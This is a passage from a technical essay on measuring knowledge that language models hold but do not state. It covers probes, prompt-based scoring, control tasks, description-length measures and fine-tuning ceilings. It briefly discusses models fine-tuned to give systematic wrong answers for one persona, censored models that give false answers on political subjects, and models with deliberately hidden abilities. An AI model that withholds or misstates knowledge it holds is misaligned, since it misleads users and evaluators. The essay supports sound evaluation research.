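By this definition, a model knows a fact only relative to a scoring method. External methods use the probabilities the model gives to words. One scores an answer by the probability that the model would generate it, and another adjusts this probability for the answer's length. A third, called P(True), uses the probability of a positive reply when the model is asked whether a proposed answer is correct. An internal method can use the model's activations, as a probe does. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external method.

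One of the paper's examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is tricky because BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
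| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8 = 0.375** | **2/8 = 0.25** | **5/8 = 0.625** | **8/8 = 1** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and $K$ is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. By plain probability, "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" comes last, so $K$ is 3/8. Adjusting for length also puts "BMW Group" above "Volvo", which lowers $K$ to 2/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", but a tie does not count. "Volvo" scores above two, so $K$ is 5/8. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so $K$ and $K^*$ are both 1.

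The probe ranked the six answers perfectly but gave its top answer a probability of only 0.465, so a tester who accepted answers above 0.5 would have rejected them all. The example is weaker evidence than it appears, because both correct answers contain the word "Volvo", which is in the question, and none of the wrong ones do. A rule that favoured words from the question would also have ranked the answers perfectly. The researchers removed questions that contained the whole correct answer, which should make this shortcut less useful in the rest of the test.

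### Hidden knowledge in three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each question has many possible answers but only one correct one, so lucky guesses are rare. For each question, the researchers took the model's most probable answer and sampled 1,000 more. On average, the samples lacked the reference answer for 64% of the questions, and in those cases the researchers added it by hand. Another language model marked each answer as right or wrong, and its labels matched human labels more than 99% of the time. To limit computation, the researchers used only one wording of each question.

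The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best external method for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For example, if an external method ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly.

The model sometimes seemed to encode an answer that it never gave. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A stricter count of 7.2% includes only questions where the ranking was perfect, the model produced no correct answer in any wording, and it gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01. The probability condition should exclude very few questions, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 would almost certainly turn up in 1,000 samples. Much of the difference between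 the two counts may therefore come from questions like the one about the Volvo B58, where the model sampled "Volvo" but never the reference answer, "Volvo Buses".

Chance is unlikely to explain most of these cases. The paper's counts imply roughly 200 different wrong answers to an average question about a spouse, and a random ranking would seldom put the right answer first. But the finding helps only a little in getting better answers, because a probe can recognise an answer it is given but can't make the model produce one. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the reference answer.

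The measure is much weaker on a lay–expert testbed. If an item has one expert answer and one popular answer, there is only one pair to rank, so $K$ is either 0 or 1, and a probe that ranks at random scores $K = 1$ on about half the items. A tester can partly correct this by adding other plausible wrong answers and several wordings of the question, or by reporting $K$ only as an average over many items.

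### Training on questions that the model knows

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model could already answer. Probes are also commonly trained on the model's replies to many questions, each labeled right or wrong. A probe could do well on such data just by detecting whether the model has the knowledge to answer a question, because most right replies come from questions where it does and most wrong ones from questions where it doesn't. Such a probe might still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

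To avoid this, the researchers kept only training questions for which the model's most probable answer was correct, which they took as a sign that it knew the fact. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one, obtained by making the model's sampling more random. The model presumably knew which answer was right, so whether it knew the fact could not explain the difference between them. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test whether other training data would have given worse results.

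The method also makes the correct answer in every training pair the one that the model prefers, so a probe might learn to detect the preferred answer. That can't be all this probe learned, because it ranked some answers first that the model never gave. On a lay–expert testbed, however, the pattern could mislead a tester who trains a probe on items where the model gives the expert answer and applies it to items where the model gives the popular one. A probe that had learned to detect preferred answers would rank the popular answers first, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model didn't know the expert ones. One precaution is to add training items for which the model gives the expert answer to a neutral question but the popular answer to a leading one.

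### Models already known to have the knowledge

Researchers can use fine-tuned models to check whether a probe follows the model's preferred answer or the correct one. Mallen and colleagues made 96 "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. In one dataset, Bob accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high. Because the same parameters produced Alice's correct answers, the researchers had good reason to believe the knowledge was present.

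They trained probes only on Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. Nothing in the training data showed whether the probe should follow the correct answer or the model's output, since the two agreed. The researchers measured the gap recovered as

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor was the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling was the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 89% of the gap, so the probe mostly continued to follow the correct answer after the model's output changed. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling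 of 0.87.

The success shows that a probe can find knowledge that a model isn't using in its answer, but it may overstate how easy this is in ordinary models. The fine-tuning was brief and taught each model one simple distinction, and probes recovered somewhat less when the researchers adjusted all the model's parameters instead of a small number of added ones. A popular misconception, by contrast, enters a model through a large amount of varied text. Mallen and colleagues doubt that every natural point of view has a representation that persists in all contexts.

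Probes did less well in a test on a larger and less artificial case. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models from Chinese developers that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, which is evidence that they have the knowledge. The researchers compared ways of telling truthful from untruthful replies to 90 questions.

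The probes were trained on unrelated statements, each of which appeared once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. They transferred to the censored subjects. But on Qwen3-32B, they did worse than showing the model its own reply, as if another model had written it, and asking whether it was accurate. On a model with eight billion parameters, the two methods did about equally well. Asking the model was nearly as accurate as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model used as an upper bound.

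The comparison shows that a tester should ask the model to check its answer before concluding that only a probe can find the knowledge. It does not establish how well probes work on large models in general, since a probe trained on more relevant data might have done better.

### What a probe may detect instead of the fact

A probe can predict correctness without access to the correct answer. Suppose a model does not know who wrote a book and names someone at random. Its activations may show that it is unsure, and the probe will rightly predict that the name is wrong. As Gekhman and colleagues point out, knowing that an answer is wrong does not mean knowing the right one. This is another reason to rank several answers to the same question.

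Question difficulty can also mislead a tester. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activations on the same question. In most cases, the two sets of probes performed about equally well. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could do well by detecting which questions are hard for models in general.

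To remove this shared pattern, the researchers looked only at questions that one model had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. A model's own activations then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical ones. The factual result suggests that activations contain some information about what a particular model can recall, but much less than the probe's overall score implies. Tests with a 32-billion-parameter model gave broadly similar results.

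Comparing answers to the same question helps here too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined activations from early in a model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer. These activations added little to predictions across different questions once the researcher accounted for difficulty. They could still separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, where difficulty is equal.

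Popular misconceptions raise a more serious problem, because a model may recall them just as it recalls facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama and Chicago often appear together in text, and a model can use the same association to say correctly that he studied there. The researchers sorted errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. A large change in the model's predictions meant that the error had come from a strong association, while a small change meant that the model had probably guessed.

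In Llama 3 8B, existing error-detection methods worked well on the guesses, with AUROCs of 0.86–0.93, but reached only 0.48–0.69 on errors that came from a strong association (0.5 is chance). Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether what it recalls is true. Strong associations were also more common for well-known subjects, causing errors on 14% of questions about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

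The belief in learning styles is probably more like the false association between Obama and Chicago than like a random guess. A probe trained on ordinary factual errors might learn to detect recall and score the popular answer as highly as the expert one, which would look like missing knowledge. However, the experiment sorted errors by cause, not by whether the model also knew the right answer, so some of the low AUROCs may reflect facts the model lacked. A tester can check whether a probe recognises false associations by trying it on misconceptions that the model reliably rejects when asked about them directly.

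An ordinary probe scores every statement somewhere between false and true, so it cannot show that the model has no information about a statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a probe with more than two categories that allows for this case. Such a probe is better suited to identifying missing knowledge, because a low score for the expert answer on an ordinary probe can mean either that the model represents the answer as false or that it has no information about it.

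### Control tasks and other checks on the probe

A probe with enough training data and enough adjustable weights may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). As a control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict the labels from a model's activations. The labels were invented for the test, so the model could not have represented them, and the probe could succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe does well on both, its selectivity is low, and its success on the real task is weak evidence about what the model represents.

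The random-label control has to be adapted for a set of questions. Words recur in the training and test data, but a question normally appears only once, so even a probe that memorises easily would score at chance on the random labels of unseen questions. A tester can instead give each belief a random label, write several items about it, and divide those items between training and testing. If the probe predicts the random labels of the new items, it has learned to recognise topics, and it could learn expert answers in the same way. In the real test, the tester can prevent this by keeping all the items about each belief together in either the training set or the test set.

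Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures, in bits, how much information a probe needs before it succeeds. In one version, the probe trains on a small batch of examples, predicts the labels of the next batch, trains on both, and so on. Each poor prediction adds to the total. The probe learns quickly and the total stays small if the activations already separate right from wrong answers clearly. The total is larger if the probe has to learn the task from its labels, even when its final accuracy is the same. Gekhman and colleagues did not use this measure, but they found that their probe did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, which suggests that it was not gradually collecting facts from its labels.

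Neither check would reveal that right and wrong answers look different. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to logical arguments, then compared probes with a classifier that used only ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format. For a four-billion-parameter model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so a classifier could detect these failures without the activations. A tester should therefore train a second classifier on the text alone and credit the probe only for what it adds to that classifier's performance. Such shortcuts in the question set can raise the score of any method that uses golden labels.

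### Knowledge that a linear probe misses

A failed probe is only weak evidence that knowledge is missing, because the model may represent the answer in a form that no weighted sum can separate. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can detect more complicated patterns. Ashuach and colleagues repeated their experiments with such probes and got similar results, which suggests that the simpler form of the original probes was not the main limitation there. Flexible probes can also learn more by themselves, so control tasks matter more when testers use them.

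The model may also not have worked out the answer yet when the probe reads its activations. In one of Villuri and colleagues' tasks, a model read a list of moves on a grid followed by a proposed final position. A probe could tell right positions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 when there were two or three moves, but only 0.58 when there were four to six. The activations contained little information about the right position in the longer problems, but the model might still have found it by working through the moves in writing.

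The same applies to expert answers that a model has to derive, such as the one about gains from trade. A probe applied as soon as the model has seen the question and answer will miss any conclusion the model can reach only through written reasoning. If the model reasons first, it may write out the answer, and the probe may detect that statement instead of an unspoken judgment.

### Whether a better prompt could find the same knowledge

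A probe may find more knowledge than a prompt only because the prompt is poor. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge by comparing the probe with every possible external method, but no experiment can try them all. They tried three and did not optimise the wording of the prompts. In every case, P(True), which asks the model to check an answer, found more knowledge than the other two, which measure how likely the model is to generate it.

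The external methods might have done better with different prompts. Prompting may explain part of the 57% gap for Gemma. The researchers gave Llama and Mistral their instructions in two parts, which Gemma does not support. Gemma answered questions poorly when they joined the parts, so they wrote a new prompt for that task but kept the joined version for P(True). They also had the models reply "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues later found that, with one arrangement of letters, a model with four billion parameters ranked valid and invalid conclusions almost exactly the wrong way round, although it ranked them well when it could answer "yes" or "no".

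In their main experiment, Villuri and colleagues gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical arguments, half with a valid conclusion and half with an invalid one. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe tested on new forms of argument had an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already had an AUROC of 0.887. The score for "yes" was always higher, usually by a larger amount when the conclusion was valid, so a simple correction, requiring a larger difference before counting the answer as "yes", would fix many of the errors. Without this comparison, the probe's result could look like a clear case of hidden knowledge.

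The researchers therefore moved the threshold, counting a reply as "yes" only if the model favoured "yes" by more than a fixed amount. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt raised it to about the same level, mostly by removing the preference for "yes"; the ranking of the conclusions changed much less. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. In a model with eight billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the yes–no scores.

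However, a misplaced threshold cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers to a question, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. The logic task also differs from recalling a fact, since its prompt contained everything the model needed. On factual questions, a better prompt or a chance to reason before judging might still have narrowed the gap. Gekhman and colleagues show that the probe found more than three external methods did, but they don't rule out that some other prompt could have found as much.

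If the answer appears in either the activations or the yes–no scores, the model has the knowledge and elicitation failed, provided that the tester has ruled out other explanations for the score. Where the answer appears affects the choice of remedy. If the model scores "true" above "false" for every claim about learning, but by less for the myths, a new threshold or a few examples may be enough. If only a probe can separate the myths from the facts, the tester might next try reasoning or further training. If neither the scores nor a probe can separate them, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may need to work out the answer in writing.

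## Fine-tuning on expert answers

Fine-tuning on expert answers gives another ceiling. The tester splits a lay–expert testbed in two, trains the model on the questions and expert answers in one part, and tests it on the questions in the other. Fine-tuning can use thousands of examples, while a few-shot prompt has room for a limited number. Unlike a probe, it can also get the model to state the answers itself. Researchers have also tested fine-tuning on models with deliberately hidden abilities, and *The Elicitation Game* recommends it for capability tests wherever possible.

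Fine-tuning can teach as well as elicit, which makes a higher score hard to interpret. If a model's score on the test questions rises from 55% to 85%, it may have started to use expert answers it already knew. It may also have learned something from the training questions that happens to work on the test questions.

### What fine-tuning can change

Some of the change from fine-tuning is in the format of the model's answers and its willingness to commit to them. A little training can show a base model how to answer, as few-shot examples do, and can stop an assistant from hedging. These changes teach the model nothing about learning styles, so it already had the knowledge behind any expert answers that appear as a result.

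Training can also teach the model a general rule. One such rule is "give the expert view", which relies on the model already knowing that view. Another is "deny whatever the statement claims", which supplies answers even to a model that has never encountered the research. If most of the training items are myths, both rules fit the labels well. If most of the test items are myths too, both produce a high score.

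The model may also learn the expert answers in the training set as new facts. These affect the test only when a test item depends on one of them, which isn't always obvious. For example, a training item about why a less productive country gains from trade doesn't mention tariffs, but the principle behind it could help a model work out the expert answer to a question about tariffs.

### The size of the training set

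The more examples a model trains on, the more it can learn from them. Shrivastava and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on about 2,000 examples, the number used in earlier experiments with internal coherence maximization, a label-free method. They compared training on golden labels with training on the model's own labels. When using its own labels, the model labeled 512 examples, trained on them, and then labeled the next 512 with its updated parameters. The best simple method closed 91–99% of the gap between the original model and one fine-tuned on golden labels.

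Shrivastava and colleagues then used about 30,000 examples from GSM8K and Alpaca, the datasets with enough golden labels. Accuracy with golden labels rose by about ten percentage points. Most label-free methods did not improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Producing all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse, but the methods tested this way still gained nothing from the larger set. The researchers conclude that the larger runs with golden labels probably taught the models something new.

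That is plausible, particularly for Alpaca, because thirty thousand human preferences contain a lot of information about the raters' tastes, but the flat label-free results do not establish it. A model that trains on its own labels also trains on its own mistakes, and more data will not correct a mistake it makes consistently. Suppose a model has learned the expert answer on learning styles but always labels the popular answer as correct. Training on golden labels could correct this error and training on its own labels could not, so the two scores would differ even though the model had learned no facts from the golden labels.

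The size of the training set also affects how good a label-free method looks. Suppose a model scores 55% before training and 75% with a label-free method. If fine-tuning on the small set of golden labels raises the score to 78%, the label-free method has recovered 87% of the gap, but only 61% if fine-tuning on the large set raises it to 88%. A tester who reports a fine-tuned ceiling should therefore also report the number of training examples.

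### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure what training adds to a model. As in Voita and Titov's method for probes, the model predicts each label before it trains on it. If it gives the correct label a probability $p$, that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. The cost is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, 3 bits when it is one eighth, and close to zero when the model is confident and right. The costs of all $n$ labels on the first pass through the data add up to the description length:

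$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its label, and $\theta_{i-1}$ the model's parameters after it has trained on the previous examples. The total is the number of bits that someone with the labels would have to send for someone without them to recover every label, provided that both start with identical copies of the model and the same list of questions, and train their copies in the same way after each label.

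Training can then continue for further passes. The finished model, with parameters $\theta^*$, still makes some errors on new questions, and its average cost there is $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ bits per label. The excess description length, or EDL, is

$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

For example, if 100 labels take 60 bits to encode on the first pass and each new label takes 0.4 bits with the finished model, the EDL is 60 − (100 × 0.4) = 20 bits. This measures only the learning that helps the model with new questions. If the labels are random, the model may memorise them, but it gets no better at predicting new ones, so the expected EDL is zero.

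Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation and teaching to produce different patterns in EDL as the training set grows. In elicitation, total EDL is small relative to the improvement, and EDL per example falls from the start because each new example adds less than the one before. In teaching, total EDL is large, and EDL per example may rise before it falls.

In a simple case of elicitation, a model has both the expert and the popular answer to every question but no information about which one the tester wants. It gives each a probability of one half, so encoding the first label takes 1 bit. Expert and popular answers always differ on a lay–expert testbed, so the model can learn from this one label which kind to give. Every later label takes 0 bits, and the total EDL stays at 1 bit however many examples follow.

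For teaching, Donoway and colleagues use a model of someone collecting coupons. A task requires $K$ separate concepts, each example shows one of them at random, and the model learns a concept when it first sees it. A label costs $\Delta$ bits more if its concept is new. After $n$ examples, the model has still not seen a share of roughly $e^{-n/K}$ of the concepts. On the first pass, it has paid the extra cost once for each concept it has seen, which comes to $\Delta K(1 - e^{-n/K})$. On $n$ new questions, it would still pay $\Delta n e^{-n/K}$ for the concepts it has missed. The difference is

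$$\text{EDL} \approx \Delta\left[K\left(1 - e^{-n/K}\right) - n e^{-n/K}\right].$$

Suppose there are 100 concepts, each worth 1 bit. Over the first ten examples, the model's total loss is about 9.5 bits. It still lacks 90% of the concepts, so its total loss on ten new questions would be about 9.0 bits. The EDL is the difference, only 0.5 bits. The table continues the calculation and compares it with the elicitation case.

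| Training examples | Concepts not yet seen | Total EDL, teaching | EDL per example, teaching | EDL per example, elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 61% | 9.0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 179 | 17% | 53.4 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 96.0 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | ≈ 0 | 100.0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

With teaching, the EDL per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept. With fewer examples, the training data covers too few concepts for the model to do well on new questions. With many more, most examples repeat material from earlier ones.

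### Evidence from trained models

Donoway and colleagues also summarise experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which they say produced these two patterns. In one experiment, they taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, before training it on the target task. The pattern changed from teaching to elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a difference between two unrelated tasks, because the researchers changed what the model knew. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, reports that a few bits from a single example can sometimes bring out much of a model's best performance.

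*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of parameters that training can change. Training 10–100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance difference between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred parameters can hold very little new knowledge, so most of the improvement from training so few presumably came from what the other parameters already contained.

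However, neither the number of bits nor the number of parameters can distinguish a shortcut from elicitation. A model needs very little information to learn the rule "answer false", which could greatly raise its score on a testbed full of myths. The small EDL and large improvement would then look like elicitation, even if the model had no expert answers. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL measures better prediction, whatever the cause.

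An early rise in EDL per example does not always mean that the model is learning the subject. In the paper's derivation for a task with a new answer format, EDL per example also rises while the model is still learning the format. The researchers recommend counting only the words that carry the answer. EDL also depends on the training settings, such as how far each example moves the parameters, so the tester has to keep these the same when comparing models.

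Individual facts hardly affect EDL when each belief appears in only the training set or only the test set, because memorising the training answers then does not help with the test questions. In the coupon model, this corresponds to a very large number of concepts, and EDL stays near zero. EDL then mainly measures formats, rules and skills that carry over to the test questions. The test score is still needed to show whether the model gives the expert answers.

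### Training a model that knows nothing

Training a model that has no prior knowledge can show what the training data supplies on its own. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words. Their test contained up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth, and BERT had to complete sentences like "Dante was born in". Handwritten prompts gave 31.1% accuracy.

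The researchers then trained the prompts by replacing most of the words with lists of numbers and adjusting these on 800 other facts about the same relation. They left BERT's parameters unchanged. Accuracy rose to 48.6%. This might suggest that BERT already knew the extra facts, since no test fact appeared in the training data and learning where Dante was born should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

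But the training facts did help with the test facts. A classifier that had no language model and gave the most common training answer for each relation was right 17.3% of the time. Another classifier, which linked words in a name to likely answers, was right 24.6% of the time. It correctly identified 62% of manufacturers, whose names can appear in the product's name, as in "BMW M Coupe". It also got almost 60% of memberships right, apparently because it linked the word "football" in a name to FIFA.

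Zhong and colleagues next trained prompts for a network with BERT's design but random parameters. The network had not been pretrained, so any correct answers had to come from the prompt training. It still got some right, mostly by giving the most common answer. When they fine-tuned the whole network, it got more right, which shows that fine-tuning could use patterns that prompt training did not pick up.

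The researchers used these controls to divide the test facts into easy and hard. They counted a fact as easy if the word-based classifier could predict it, or if a fine-tuned BERT could after they had randomised either all its parameters or only its word embeddings. About 31% of the facts were easy. Trained prompts raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. The gain on hard facts is therefore better evidence than the gain on easy facts that the model had knowledge the handwritten prompts did not bring out.

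Even this division is rough. A hard fact may follow from some pattern that the controls did not find, and BERT may know an easy fact that it could also have guessed. Training also made some answers worse. With the handwritten prompt, BERT placed the mountain Snowdon in Wales, which is true, although the expected answer was the continent. The trained prompts produced "Antarctica", the most common answer for that relation.

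On a lay–expert testbed, a random network can reveal crude patterns, such as a surplus of "false" labels or a tendency for statements with "not" to be true, but not a rule like "familiar claims are false", because it has had no pretraining to make any claim familiar. A small language model can learn that rule, so a useful second control would be a model like the smallest one that Calderon and colleagues tested, which had stored few of their facts. It will hold a few expert answers, so its score may slightly exaggerate what the training data supplied.

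### Grades of factual knowledge

Another approach is to measure how well a model knows each fact before fine-tuning, then see which facts the training brings out. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples about the same relation. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

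The researchers sorted the facts into four grades and fine-tuned separate copies of the model, each on facts from a single grade. The table shows the rule for each grade and the test accuracy of three of these copies. They used early stopping, ending training when accuracy on a separate set of development questions was highest.

| Grade of test fact | Correct answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts | Trained on HighlyKnown | Trained on MaybeKnown | Trained on Unknown |
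|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 most probable answers | 24% | 98.7 | 98.4 | 95.6 |
| MaybeKnown | Some of the 10 | 23% | 60.1 | 69.9 | 52.9 |
| WeaklyKnown | None of the 10, some of the 160 sampled | 17% | 9.0 | 12.1 | 6.5 |
| Unknown | None of the 170 | 36% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| All facts | | 100% | 40.5 | 43.6 | 37.5 |

Accuracy on the Unknown facts in the test set never exceeded 3.2% in these runs, even after 50 passes through the training data. This supports using fine-tuning as a ceiling, since training on some facts did not give the model the answers to others. The result doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because the solved examples in the prompts came from the same relation. A model that could guess "FIFA" from the pattern would probably have done so at least once in 170 answers, and the fact would not have counted as Unknown.

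The results also show that a fine-tuned ceiling can be too low. After fine-tuning, the model still got most WeaklyKnown facts wrong, although it had produced the right answer at least once before training. Some of those earlier answers were probably lucky guesses, such as "journalist" for one man's occupation. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave a better overall score than training on HighlyKnown ones, mainly because the model then answered more of the other MaybeKnown questions correctly.

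### Why unknown facts are learned more slowly

Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, and it learned the known ones much faster. When accuracy on the development questions peaked, after five to ten passes, the model gave the right answer for most of the known training facts but only a small share of the unknown ones. The unknown facts had done little harm by then, since removing them from the training set hardly changed the test score.

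Longer training was harmful. The copy trained only on Unknown facts answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly with early stopping, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. The researchers fitted a linear equation to the results of all their mixtures:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the training set and the two values of $N$ count the known and unknown training facts that the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about four points. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after full training. The damage extended to kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, although it was smaller there.

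How quickly a model learns an expert answer is therefore a clue to whether it already knew that answer. The clue is weaker on questions where lay people and experts disagree, because training may have to overcome a strong preference for the popular answer. A model might learn the expert answer on learning styles slowly even though it had stored that answer before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, and their questions had no popular wrong answers.

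Training a model to decline questions can lower the number it gets right. In a further experiment, the researchers took a training set in which half the facts were Unknown and changed the labels of those facts to "I don't know". The resulting model answered only 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% of all the questions. The model trained on the original labels answered every question and got 43.0% right. A tester who wants to estimate the most a model can get right should therefore train it to answer every question, even if a product would be safer with a model that sometimes declines.

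The grade Unknown also doesn't prove that the model lacks a fact, because the model may have encoded it, in Calderon and colleagues' sense, without either prompting or fine-tuning bringing it out.

Lucky guesses are again a problem with true-or-false questions. A model guessing at random would get some but not all of its ten most probable answers right 99.8% of the time, so it would seem to partly know nearly every fact. The tester should use open questions or compare the model's results with those expected from guessing.

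### Later work on the grades

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reuses the grades to study fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. It reduces the grades to three, according to whether the model answers correctly on all, some or none of the prompts. This takes less compute, but the Unknown group then includes facts that only repeated sampling would have found.

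Fine-tuning can also remove knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown facts outside the training set to about 80%, some 13 points below the level before training. Accuracy stayed at about 95% when the training set contained only known facts, and settled at about 92% with self-distillation, which uses the model's own earlier predictions as training targets. Ordinary fine-tuning caused much greater losses on MaybeKnown facts. Training only on HighlyKnown facts seemed to make WeaklyKnown ones even harder to recall, possibly because it adapts the model to facts it recalls easily.

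If a fine-tuned model misses an item, the fine-tuning itself may be the cause. A tester can check this by giving the original model the same questions. If the original model answers an item reliably, it had the knowledge before fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuned model gets the item wrong.

### A protocol for lay–expert testbeds

As with a probe, the tester should keep all items about one belief on the same side of the train-test split. The same goes for items that rest on one principle, such as those about trade and tariffs. It also helps to train on some fields, such as medicine and psychology, and test on another, such as economics. A rule that works in only one field will then help the model little, though a rule such as "answer false" can still carry over.

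Next, the tester fine-tunes fresh copies of the model on increasing numbers of examples, such as 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, with the same settings each time. The tester should use a separate development set to decide when to stop training, and should repeat the small runs with several random selections of training items, because one unusual item can change the result. If accuracy rises from 55% to 82% with 64 examples and reaches only 84% with 1,024, the examples probably showed the model which format, viewpoint or simple rule to use. If accuracy is still rising at 1,024, the model may be learning the subject, or slowly losing its preference for popular answers. Reporting the whole curve lets readers see how much the ceiling depends on the amount of training.

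Many collections of misconceptions are too small to supply both training and test questions. Richter and colleagues used 20 neuromyths, and Koopman and Zuccon used 50 myths in their 2025 study of psychological misconceptions. With so few items, the tester can test on all of them and train on factual questions from elsewhere, preferably ones where a popular belief also conflicts with an expert finding.

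Finally, the tester trains the two controls on the same examples: a network with the model's design but random parameters, and a much smaller language model. Suppose the large model rises from 55% to 82%, the small one from 52% to 58%, and the random network stays at 50%. Patterns in the labels then explain little of the improvement, and most of it probably comes from knowledge already in the large model. If the small model instead rises from 52% to 78%, the tester should look for a rule that works without the expert answers. The tester can do this by comparing the wording of the items that the small model gets right only after training.

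## How a ceiling can score high without knowledge

A method with golden labels can sometimes score well on a lay–expert testbed even if the model has none of the expert answers. Because the popular answer is wrong on every item, the method can learn to predict what the public thinks and choose the opposite. This applies to few-shot prompting, probes and fine-tuning.

### Inverting public opinion

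Suppose a tester has 400 statements, such as "Lessons work better when they match a student's learning style". Experts accept half the statements and reject the other half, and the public takes the opposite view on every one. The model has no knowledge of the research, but its training text contained plenty of ordinary opinion, so it can predict the majority view on 97% of the statements. Without examples, it repeats that view and scores 3%.

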